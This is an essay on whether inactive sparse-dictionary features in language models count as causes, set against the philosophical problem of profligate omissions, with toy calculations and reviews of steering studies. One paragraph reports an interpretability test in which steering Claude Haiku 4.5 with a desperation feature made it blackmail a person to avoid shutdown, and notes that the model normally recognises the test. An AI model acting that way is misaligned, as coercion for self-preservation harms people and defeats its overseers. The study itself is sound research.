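# When an inactive feature counts as a cause: sparse dictionaries and the problem of profligate omissions

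## Sparse features, interventions and absences as causes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-describes the internal state of a larger one. Its dictionary usually has far more units than the state has coordinates, and on any one input nearly all the units are at zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network computes its outputs, use the few units above zero to explain why a language model produced a particular word. They rarely include the units at zero, although some of these would have changed the word had they been active. Philosophers have long argued over whether something that did not happen can be a cause and, if so, which of the countless things that did not happen count as causes. The same problem arises for a dictionary's inactive units.

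### How a dictionary describes an internal state

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer's internal state is a vector of numbers. The individual coordinates of this vector, called neurons, are awkward units of analysis because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also gives, is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

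A sparse autoencoder offers dictionary features in place of neurons. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that the feature adds to the state when it is active. From an internal state $x$ the autoencoder computes the activations $z_i$, and from these an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original state:

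$$z_i=\sigma(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

The numbers $b_i$ and the vector $c$ are constants learned in training. The quantity in brackets is the feature's score, and the function $\sigma$ turns that score into an activation of zero or more. Training adjusts the vectors so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ over a large body of text. In the standard version it minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

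where the second term penalises activity, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more zeros.

Much of the work on these dictionaries concerns the choice of $\sigma$. ReLU, the oldest option, sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It is used with the penalty just described, which also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) brought to sparse autoencoders, has a learned threshold for each feature and sets scores below it to zero, leaving those above it unchanged. TopK, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher decides in advance how many features can be active. Common values of $k$ range from 32 to 150.

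A toy dictionary shows the difference. The state is $x=(3,1)$, and three features have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Each direction serves as both encoder and decoder vector, and the constants are zero, so the scores are 3, 1 and −1. ReLU gives the activations 3, 1 and 0, and the weighted sum rebuilds $(3,1)$ exactly. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 for every feature gives 3, 0 and 0, and the rebuilt state is $(3,0)$. TopK with $k=1$ gives the same result, but here feature 2 is at zero because feature 1 scored higher, not because its own score fell below a threshold.

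These standard designs keep activations at or above zero by convention. Newer designs such as AbsTopK, one of several that *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares, select features by the absolute value of their scores and keep the sign, so activations can be negative.

### Transcoders and the size of the dictionary

Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, contains a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the state at every token position separately. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state from that same state. A transcoder takes the input of the MLP and predicts its output $y$:

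$$\hat{y}=c+\sum_i z_i\,d_i,\qquad z_i=\sigma(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

The formulas look almost identical, but here $x$ is the block's input and $\hat{y}$ approximates its output. The features therefore describe a step of computation, and a researcher can replace the MLP with the transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, rated 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

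A cross-layer transcoder goes further. A feature still takes its activation from the state at one layer, but it contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}\ \sum_i z_i^{\,\ell'}\,d_i^{\,\ell'\to\ell}$$

One feature can then stand for a computation that would otherwise appear as a chain of near-copies, one per layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The largest had 30 million features across all layers. In training, the researchers aimed to have active features in the low hundreds at each token position. If 300 are active at each position, that is one feature in 100,000, and a ten-token prompt yields 300 million activations, of which about 3,000 are above zero.

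Smaller dictionaries also leave most features inactive, though the proportion is less extreme. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, 32,768 features and allowed 360 active features per token across all layers, which leaves 99.97% of the dictionary at zero. Some features are almost permanently inactive. In their JumpReLU dictionary, 41.2% of the features had not activated once in the last 8.2 million training tokens, compared with about 3% in their TopK dictionaries.

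### Activations as variables in a causal model

A causal model consists of variables, the values they take on a given occasion, and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Andreas and Guenther (2022) apply the term to small networks of idealised neurons. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) write a whole deep network in the same form, with each layer a deterministic function of the one before. A dictionary supplies different variables for the same system, namely the activation of each feature at each token position.

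For a cross-layer transcoder the equations are unusually simple. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between token positions, along with its normalisation factors. The score of a later feature $t$ is then a plain sum over everything earlier that feeds into it:

$$\text{score}_t=\sum_s z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The sum runs over earlier features, the input tokens, and error terms for what the dictionary failed to reproduce. A feature with $z_s=0$ contributes nothing to the sum, so inactive features do not appear in the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw, which show how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the output. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ still determines what an inactive feature would have contributed at any positive activation. A feature can therefore contribute nothing and still make a difference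 by being at zero.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside while the rest of the system responds as usual. It need not be a human action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out. To change feature $i$'s activation from $z_i$ to $v$ on a given prompt, a researcher adds $(v-z_i)\,d_i$ to the internal state and lets the later layers run. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the case $v=0$, which switches an active feature off. They switched off features whose decoder vectors promote a coherent group of words, and compared the effect on the word each feature promotes most with the effect of switching off a matched feature that promotes no such group. Switching off the feature with the coherent group had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on model and layer.

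An outcome *counterfactually depends* on a fact if the outcome would have been different had the fact been different. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul describe the paradigm case, in which two events both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first.

The toy dictionary can show both ideas. Suppose that the model must choose between the words "Paris" and "Rome", that the first coordinate of the state is the score of "Paris" and the second that of "Rome", and that the higher score wins. The state $(3,1)$ gives "Paris". Starting from the ReLU activations 3, 1 and 0:

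| Intervention | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | Paris |
| Feature 1 off | (0, 1) | Rome |
| Feature 2 off | (3, 0) | Paris |
| Feature 3 on, at 1 | (2.4, 1.8) | Paris |
| Feature 3 on, at 2 | (1.8, 2.6) | Rome |

The output depends on feature 1 being active and does not depend on feature 2. It also depends on feature 3 being inactive if the alternative is an activation value of 2, but not if the alternative is a value of 1. For an active feature, zero is the obvious value to compare with, but an inactive feature has no single obvious alternative. A claim about the effect of activating it is therefore incomplete without a stated activation value.

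An *actual cause* is something that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* contrasts such singular claims with general ones. "Feature 1 tends to raise the score of 'Paris'" is a general claim, while "feature 1's activation of 3 made the model write 'Paris' here" is a claim of actual causation. The simplest test for actual causation is counterfactual dependence, which has known failures. Suppose two features each add 3 to the score of "Paris", so that the state is $(6,1)$. Switching off either one leaves $(3,1)$ and the output stays the same, so by the simple test neither feature is a cause. Andreas and Guenther describe the usual repair, which is to look for dependence under some altered circumstance. In this example, the output does depend on one feature when the other is already off. Such redundancy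 is common enough in networks that *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites it as a reason why switching off a feature may not remove the matching behaviour.

All of this assumes that the dictionary models the network accurately, but it does so only partly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. Adding error terms makes the two systems match exactly on a single prompt, but they can still respond differently to an intervention. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two systems had broadly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), and the discrepancies grew with every further layer. A counterfactual derived from the dictionary's equations is therefore a hypothesis about the network, which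 researchers test by intervening in the network itself.

### Causation by omission

Many philosophers take causes to be events, which makes an omission, the non-occurrence of an event, an odd candidate for a cause. Causal modelling avoids this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, causal modellers often take causes and effects to be the values of variables, and a value of zero can be a cause just as any other value can. This still leaves the problem that too many omissions would count as causes.

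A gardener promises to water a plant while its owner is out of town but does not, and the plant dies. Most people would call the gardener's failure a cause of the death, and it passes the counterfactual test, since the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it. But the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. Bernstein uses these cases in *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions* to introduce the problem of profligate omissions, which is that if any omissions are causes, all of them seem to be.

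A causal model of the story shows the problem. Let $G$ be 1 if the gardener waters the plant and 0 otherwise, define $Q$ the same way for the Queen, and let the plant survive if at least one of them is 1. Both are in fact 0, and changing either one to 1 saves the plant. $G$ and $Q$ play the same role in the equation, which omits the gardener's promise, the difference most people would cite between them.

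Some explanations of a neural network's behavior have to cite an omission, and a rule that no omission is a cause would exclude them. Ameisen and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. An explanation of why the model answers has to mention that the "can't answer" features were inactive. But the same dictionary holds tens of millions of other inactive features, and nobody wants to cite them all.

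### Three things that "absence" can mean

A feature is inactive when $z_i=0$ at a given token position on a given input. This is a fact about a dictionary applied to a network, whereas a missing concept is a fact about the input, such as a prompt in which no dog appears. The two often occur together, since a feature for dogs should be at zero when there are no dogs, but each can occur without the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a feature for words that start with S that can be inactive on the word "short", even though the concept is present, because a more specific feature for "short" includes part of its direction. A feature can also be active when its concept is absent. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. Which features a dictionary contains, and therefore which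 can be inactive, is partly an accident of training. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

A unit that signals a missing concept differs from an inactive feature because it is active when the concept is missing. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes an absence when adding a concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. In their main example, an image classifier finds more evidence for "Irish setter" when the snouts of other breeds are missing from the picture. The neuron's positive activation is an ordinary candidate for a cause, so we can explain its effect without citing an inactive unit. The neuron's inactivity may even indicate that the concept is present.

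An inactive feature's activation of zero does not show what its score was. In the toy dictionary, feature 3 had a score of −1, but ReLU would also have given zero for a score of −0.01. Hesse and colleagues note that methods that use only activations after ReLU therefore cannot distinguish a unit that something in the input suppressed from one that nothing in the input excited. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to examine the scores and the separate contributions that produced them.

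## The profligacy argument applied to inactive features

The problem of profligate omissions is a major objection to the counterfactual theory of causation that David Lewis published in 1973. On his theory, one event causes another if the second counterfactually depends on the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. Peter Menzies objected in *Difference-Making in Context* (2004) that this lets in too many causes. *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation* (Baltimore 2011) quotes Menzies's opening example, a smoker who develops lung cancer. The man would not have developed cancer if he had not smoked, had no lungs, or never been born. Menzies thought it absurd to say that the man's birth caused his cancer. We ordinarily treat birth and lungs as background conditions, but Lewis's theory does not distinguish these from causes.

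Lewis also counted absences as causes, which makes the list of causes far longer. Menzies's second example was the gardener and everyone else who failed to water the plant. He called this the problem of profligate causes, and Carolina Sartorio calls it the "Queen of England problem".

In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) turned the test into a definition: the non-occurrence of an event of type A caused an event b if and only if b would not have occurred had an A-type event occurred. The definition works well in easy cases. If Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids and they die when she stops, her failure to water them counts as a cause. But so do the failures of the other neighbours, and of people on the far side of the world who have never heard of the orchids. Similarly, a geranium survives a London winter because there was no frost, but also because no hungry koala came to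 eat it. Such absences can be listed endlessly, since the orchids would also have lived if a sprinkler had gone off by accident, or if a cow had flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. Beebee doubts that people regard all these absences as causes and simply never mention them, because she thinks most people would refuse to accept each of them as equally a cause. She holds that no absence causes anything.

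Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, accepted every absence on the list as a cause. He wrote that if absences cause anything, there is a lot of causation by absence, and that an absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive right now. On his view, we don't mention most of these causes because doing so would be irrelevant or misleading, or because everyone already knows about them. *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* (2025) contrasts this permissive response with a conservative one, which looks for a criterion that counts only some absences as causes. It also raises a difficulty for Lewis, because people who are asked about the Dalai Lama's failure to water Flora's plant deny that it was a cause, rather than just leaving it unmentioned.

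The profligacy problem is narrower than an older one, the selection problem. In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) describe a woman, Sam, who goes away for the weekend after her friend Mary has agreed to water her plant. Mary doesn't water it, and it dies. The plant would have lived if Mary had watered it or if Sam had stayed home, yet we cite Mary's failure and not Sam's trip. The selection problem is to explain why we cite one such cause rather than another, and it arises for causes of every kind. The profligacy problem is to explain why Mary's failure to water the plant counts as a cause and George Bush's failure to water it does not. Henne and colleagues add that a solution need not leave exactly one cause for each effect. If two friends had promised to water the plant, both failures could count, provided Bush's did not. Similarly, a criterion for features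 could admit a dozen inactive ones and still succeed if it excluded the thousands of others.

### The argument in four steps

With features in place of people, the argument runs:

1. An absence on which an outcome counterfactually depends is a cause of that outcome.
2. For an inactive feature, the alternative to absence is any positive activation.
3. Many inactive features, at some positive activation, would change the output.
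4. So many absences caused this output.

Because premise 2 says "any", the output depends on a feature's inactivity as long as at least one positive activation would have changed the output. Under a stricter version, only the closest situation in which the feature is active would count. For a ReLU feature, the activation in that situation is barely above zero, so the output would hardly ever change and premise 3 would fail.

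This would be an easy way out of the problem, but it excludes too much. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, barely positive activations of the "can't answer" features would not stop the model from answering, yet the inactivity of these features is the kind that an explanation should cite. Lewis met a similar difficulty with events. The closest alternative to an event is almost exactly like it and has almost the same effects, so comparing the two reveals little about what the event caused. He instead considered a range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the event and did not say how distant is too distant, whereas Premise 2 sets no limit on how distant an alteration can be.

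Responses to the argument differ over which premise, if any, to reject. Beebee rejects premise 1 for every absence. Philosophers who appeal to default values or norms reject it for most absences, because they hold that an absence can be a cause only if it departs from a default or breaches a norm. Those who rank situations by how normal they are can keep premise 1 and restrict premise 2, so that an activation counts as an alternative only if the situation containing it is normal enough. Another way to restrict premise 2 is to limit the alternatives to features that could easily have been active on the prompt. Premise 3 is a claim about networks, and experiments that switch on inactive features support it, at least for large enough activations. Lewis would keep all three premises, accept the conclusion, and explain why nobody lists all the causes.

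Another proposal, which Weslake examines, is that a complete causal claim has the form "C rather than C′ caused E rather than E′". In the toy dictionary, feature 3's being at 0 rather than 2 caused the model to write "Paris" rather than "Rome". This form is useful for inactive features because anyone making the claim must state the alternative activation. But it doesn't reduce the number of inactive features that count as causes, since every feature that can change the output at some activation yields a true claim of this form.

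### How many absences?

A simple model of the last step of a language model gives a way to count. The *logit* of a token is the score from which the model computes that token's probability, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely one. Suppose that the actual token leads its rival by a margin $m$. Each token's logit is the product of the final internal state with a fixed vector for that token, $u_{\text{actual}}$ or $u_{\text{rival}}$. Activating feature $i$ at $a$ adds $a\,d_i$ to the state, and so moves the gap towards the rival by

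$$a\,w_i,\qquad w_i=d_i\cdot(u_{\text{rival}}-u_{\text{actual}})$$

The token flips when $a\,w_i>m$. A feature with a positive $w_i$ has a threshold activation of $m/w_i$, and a feature with a zero or negative $w_i$ cannot put the rival ahead at any activation. In the toy dictionary, the margin was 2 and feature 3 had a $w_i$ of 1.4, so its threshold was about 1.43. An activation of 1 therefore left "Paris" in place, and an activation of 2 replaced it.

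Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, 100 active and 9,900 inactive. Let the $w_i$ of the inactive features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and let $m=3$, which makes the actual token about 20 times as probable as its rival. These numbers are assumed, not measured. If activations cannot exceed 10, a feature can flip the token only if its $w_i$ is above 0.3, three standard deviations above the mean. About 0.135% of a normal distribution lies above that point, which gives 13 of the 9,900 features. If activations can go up to 20, a $w_i$ above 0.15 is enough, and about 660 features qualify. Doubling the limit therefore multiplies the number of causes by about 50. With no limit, every feature with a positive $w_i$ would flip the token at some activation, and about half of them, or 4,950, have one.

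The other choice is what to count as a change in the output. An explanation might concern the token itself, or the gap between the two logits, and almost every inactive feature would alter the gap by some amount:

| What counts as a change | Activations up to 10 | Activations up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap moves by more than 0.01 in either direction | 9,820 | 9,860 |
| Gap moves by more than 1 in either direction | 3,140 | 6,110 |
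| Token flips | 13 | 660 |

For the same dictionary and prompt, the number of absent causes ranges from 13 to nearly 10,000, although the network's behaviour is identical in every cell of the table. Premise 3 is true in every cell if 13 counts as many, but how bad the conclusion looks depends on two decisions that whoever uses the argument has to make.

Lewis also had trouble with small changes. He wanted an event to count as a cause if it affected whether, when or how the effect happened. He saw that this would let in many spurious causes, since a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the flight of a rock and hence the way a bottle breaks. Part of his answer was that we may usually neglect negligible differences. The top row of the table shows what happens if we don't. Neglecting them still requires us to choose a cutoff, and the middle row shows how many absences pass a fairly demanding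 one.

With activations up to 10, lowering the margin from 3 to 2 also raises the number of features that could flip the token from 13 to about 225. An output with a small margin therefore has many more absent causes than one with a large margin, which is at least a sensible result, since more things could have changed it.

Beebee's cow and sprinkler are single events, but she notes that combinations of events would also have saved the orchids. Similarly, with activations up to 10, about 750,000 pairs of inactive features could flip the token together, though neither feature could alone. Anyone who objects to counting 13 causes will also object to counting these pairs.

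The model leaves out much of a real network. It has one rival token, whereas a real vocabulary has tens of thousands, and a feature that does nothing for this rival may lift another token above the actual one, which would raise the count. It has no later layers, which might amplify the change, cancel it, or activate other features in response. It also omits normalisation, the step that rescales the internal state, so in a real network the gap does not move in proportion to $a$. Finally, the normal distribution has thin tails, so if a dictionary contains even a few dozen features that specialise in promoting the rival, the count for low activations will be well above 13. Even with these corrections, the count would still depend on the permitted activation and on what counts as a change.

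### Two differences from the plant

Watering a plant comes in degrees, as activating a feature does. A drop would not have saved the orchids, and a flood might have killed them. But we take "if Flora had watered them" to mean an ordinary watering, so the alternative is fairly definite before anyone asks about causes. "If the feature had been active" has no such ordinary meaning. We might use the feature's largest activation in training or its average when active, but one can be above the feature's threshold and the other below it. For features that never activate, neither number exists. Lewis allowed that one thing can be more of a cause than another in several respects, including how far the alterations of the cause are from what actually happened. We might therefore say that a feature with a low threshold is more of a cause than one with a high threshold. His account gives us reasons to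 prefer some absences to others, but no single scale for ranking them.

The number of absences also depends on the dictionary, which researchers choose. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 300,000 and 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the stipulated distribution held for both the smallest and the largest, and activations could go up to 10, the smallest would contain about 400 features able to flip the token at a single position and the largest about 40,000. The output would then have a hundred times as many causes under the largest dictionary, even though the language model, the prompt and the output were the same.

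Part of this growth comes from *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found that each feature promoting "during" was active on only some of them. These features became less general as the dictionary grew. Suppose "during" narrowly loses to another word on some prompt. If only one feature promotes "during", its inactivity is one absent cause, but with ten such features there may be ten absent causes, because activating any one of the features would have put "during" ahead.

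In the paper on holes, absences multiply in a similar way. Some people are born with a hole between the two sides of the heart, which lets oxygen-poor blood through. Surgeons can patch the hole with Gore-Tex or pericardium, the membrane around the heart. Either patch would have prevented the patient's lack of oxygen, so by the counterfactual test the absence of each was a cause, as was the absence of heart tissue. Every other material that could fill the hole adds another absence to the list of causes, though the heart has not changed.

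Grouping the split features would remove some of the excess. When Ameisen and colleagues explain an output, they group active features with related meanings by hand and treat each group as one unit. Ten inactive features that promote "during" could likewise form a group and count as a single absence. This seems right, because a causal explanation ought not to change when we describe the same thing in finer detail. But grouping does not help with features that promote the rival for unrelated reasons, and a larger dictionary may also have features for concepts that the smaller one lacked. There are also millions of inactive features, too many to sort by hand.

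The problem may extend beyond the features of one dictionary. Baltimore raises a comparable problem for Lewis, who believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If Santa Claus had watered Baltimore's lawn, it would not have wilted. So if Santa exists in some other world, he is among those responsible, which conflicts with Lewis's view that nothing in one world can affect another. A feature found only in the second of two dictionaries is in a somewhat similar position. It is not a variable in the first dictionary's causal model, but a researcher could still add its direction to the internal state and perhaps flip the token. The same is true of countless directions that no dictionary has learned. A dictionary keeps the list of absences finite, but only because its training happened to produce those features and not others.

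### Why active features are easier to rank

Active features raise a version of the smoker's problem. If a feature is active on all English prose and the output would have been different without it, the feature resembles the smoker's lungs. The lists of causes can also be long, since even a short prompt can give an attribution graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues shorten the lists by ranking the parts of the graph by their influence on the output and dropping the weakest. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes may remain, but a reader can start with the most influential.

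This works because an active feature made a contribution of a definite size. In the simple model, moving a feature from its actual activation $z_i$ to a new value $v$ shifts the gap towards the rival by

$$(v-z_i)\,w_i$$

For an active feature, the natural comparison is with $v=0$, and the shift is then $-z_iw_i$. The prompt and the network determine both $z_i$ and $w_i$. This shift is the feature's actual contribution with its sign reversed, so ranking features by their contributions agrees with ranking them by the effect of removing them. An inactive feature has $z_i=0$, so its contribution is zero whatever its $w_i$. The effect of activating it is $v\,w_i$, where $v$ is a value the analyst has to choose.

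A ranking by actual contribution therefore treats all inactive features alike. A "can't answer" feature that another feature has suppressed ranks the same as a feature for an obscure programming error that nothing in the prompt could have activated. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features matter, and that this assumption is sometimes false. A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, but that gives up one of the method's main attractions, which is being able to explore an output without starting from a hypothesis.

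If we leave out $v$ and rank inactive features by $w_i$ alone, the ranking shows what each feature can do to outputs of this type, but not which absences mattered to this output. The features at the top are those with the lowest thresholds for flipping the token. In the simple model, $w_i$ depends only on the feature's direction and the two tokens, so the order would be the same on every prompt where "Paris" beats "Rome", whether the prompt was about Italian history or French cheese. A feature that came close to activating would also rank no higher than one that had no chance of activating, if their weights were equal.

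## What switching on an inactive feature does to the output

Premise 3 of the profligacy argument is that many inactive features would change the output at some positive activation. Testing this requires switching on an inactive feature, but most experiments on dictionary features remove an active one instead.

### Removing a feature and adding one

Removing feature $i$, usually called ablation, means subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the internal state. An inactive feature has $z_i = 0$, so ablation measures only what an active feature contributed. To add the feature, a researcher adds $a\,d_i$ for some chosen activation $a$. The resulting change in the output is the feature's effect if activated. Adding a feature is called steering when the aim is to change what a model writes. Steering can also increase the activation of an already active feature, so only steering experiments that start with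 the feature inactive test the premise.

The effect of removing a feature is a poor guide to the effect of adding it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found cases where the two effects differed completely. He trained a toy network to represent 32 known concepts in 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of the concepts. He then trained dictionaries on the network's internal states and, for each concept, picked the unit whose direction matched best, ignoring the sign. In a badly trained dictionary, 17 of the 22 matching units never activated when their concept was present, so removing them did nothing, even where the directions matched almost perfectly. In a well-trained dictionary, this happened for 2 of the 22. In a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, it happened for 1 of the 7 concepts that had a good match.

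Some of these units were silent because they lost the TopK competition. Others were silent because the toy network had stored two concepts in exactly opposite directions. One unit then matches both concepts, but it activates only for the concept whose sign agrees with its own. In five such pairs, removing the unit had no effect on the other concept, yet steering through the same unit changed that concept's output with high specificity. Steering through a silent unit can therefore have a strong effect even when removing it has none. However, a standard feature could not produce this effect by activating, because steering towards the other concept means adding a negative multiple of the unit's direction, and a standard feature's activation cannot go below zero.

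### Adding features at large strengths

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) come closest to a direct test on a random sample. They drew 100 features at random from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two open-weight models from Google, and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. They then ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the largest activation that any feature had on that prompt. A randomly chosen feature is very likely to be inactive on a three-word prompt, so nearly all these trials must have switched on an inactive feature.

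Each feature's output score is the rise in the probability of whichever of its 20 tokens ranked highest, weighted by rank. About 60% of the features scored below 0.01. The other 40% or so raised the probability of one of their own tokens by roughly a percentage point or more. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, that would be about 6,500 features per layer on average. These features were mostly in the last third of the network. Features in the first half tended to have output scores near zero and high input scores, meaning the tokens that activate them are also the ones their directions promote. Arad and colleagues call these input features, since they mainly respond to what is in the text, and call features with high output scores output features. Few features scored high on both.

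The 40% figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many inactive features can change the output. It is too high as a guide to ordinary activations, because it comes from steering at ten times the prompt's largest activation. But the output score covers only the feature's own 20 tokens, so it misses other changes. For example, one layer-8 feature for the word "primary" scored almost zero, yet strong steering with it made the model write "school" repeatedly.

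In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They set 12,000 features from one layer, one at a time, to an activation of 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. They classed 1,322 of them (11%) as steerable. A feature scores high on their measure if it moves probability onto a few concepts, so one that spreads probability over hundreds of concepts scores low even though it changes the output.

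A single feature can also change behaviour that people care about. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with several features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Adding one of the features made it blackmail the person, while adding any of the others had no effect. Some of the features may already have been slightly active, but the refusal still depended on that one feature not being highly active.

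Together these experiments make premise 3 hard to deny as it stands, because the premise allows any positive activation.

### Looking for a shortcut

Nobody can steer with every inactive feature on every prompt, so it would help to predict a feature's effect from something easier to obtain. Several recent studies show that the obvious predictors are unreliable, but most of these studies removed or weakened active features, so they apply to inactive ones only by analogy.

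We can't always predict from a feature's description how changing the feature will affect the output. Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to be about green, judging by the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the question was about the hex value of green.

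They then collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the output when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature came first, 1 means it came last, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activate each feature, and 0.446 when also given the tokens each feature promotes. Adding the later features that each candidate connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is not far from guessing. The test bears on inactive features only by analogy, because it multiplied each activation by a negative number, which leaves an inactive feature at zero.

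Activation frequency is no better as a predictor. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared it with an estimate of each feature's causal importance in 20 dictionaries. The overall correlation was only 0.24. It was negative in three of the four types of dictionary, where rarely active features tended to be more important, but 0.74 in TopK dictionaries. Their importance score is the size of a feature's activation times the output's sensitivity to it, averaged over inputs. Inputs on which the feature is inactive add zero to the score, so this evidence too is only an analogy for the effect of switching on an inactive feature.

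In one control, Sarkar and Deka kept a dictionary's directions but replaced its encoder with a random one, which activated nearly all of the 16,384 features. The number of features above their importance threshold rose from 328 to 3,040. They had set the threshold so that 2% of the dictionary, or 328 features, would exceed it, so only the ninefold increase is informative. The increase suggests that many normally silent directions would affect the output if activated, although a random encoder produces patterns of activation that no text would.

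A feature's effect on one prompt may not hold on others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how every logit changed. Of 239 features involved in tasks such as copying, rule-following and translation, only 3 had a stable effect, meaning that they changed the logits in the same direction each time. Features tied to facts about cities and countries were also rarely stable: 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in three dictionaries. The classification was strict, and 159 of the 239 features fitted none of its categories. Still, the variation makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because the logits of different tokens must rise to copy "apple" and "car".

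In the simple model of a network's last step, the weight $w_i$ was the same on every prompt with the same two competing tokens. If inactive features behave like the active ones that Hoang and colleagues removed, the effect of a feature in an earlier layer can vary even between such prompts, because it also depends on what the later layers do with the rest of the text. A trial on "In my experience," may therefore be a poor guide to the same feature's effect on a prompt about Paris.

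The last candidate is the statistical association between a feature's activation and the model's behaviour, which researchers often use to choose features for steering. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores do not in general determine an intervention's effect. Their proof compares the network with a hypothetical second network that gives the same output on every observed prompt but responds differently along a direction in which the observed states never vary. Every correlation computed from the observed prompts is the same for both networks, yet steering along that direction could have an effect of any size and either sign. A feature that is inactive throughout the sample is an extreme case, because a constant activation has no correlation with anything.

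With access to the network's weights, researchers can do better. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the internal state, a vector that gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate. The estimated effect of activating feature $i$ at $a$ is then

$$a\,(d_i\cdot g)$$

If the output is the difference between two logits, $d_i\cdot g$ replaces $w_i$ and, unlike $w_i$, depends on the prompt. One backward pass through the network gives $g$, which can be used to estimate the effect of switching on each inactive feature in that layer.

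Guo and colleagues tested this estimate on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by steering at the last token of the prompt. For small steps, it closely matched the measured effect. When they pushed features by their largest observed activation, the estimate had the right sign for nearly all of them, but at five times that strength it was wrong by more than half for most. Some of this evidence comes directly from inactive features, since in three of the models roughly a third of the selected features never activated at the last token. However, the measured effect was an average over pushes in both directions, and an inactive feature's activation can only increase. The result is also a reason to distrust very strong steering as a guide to the effects of ordinary activations, because the network responds differently to large pushes than to small ones.

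### States the network never visits

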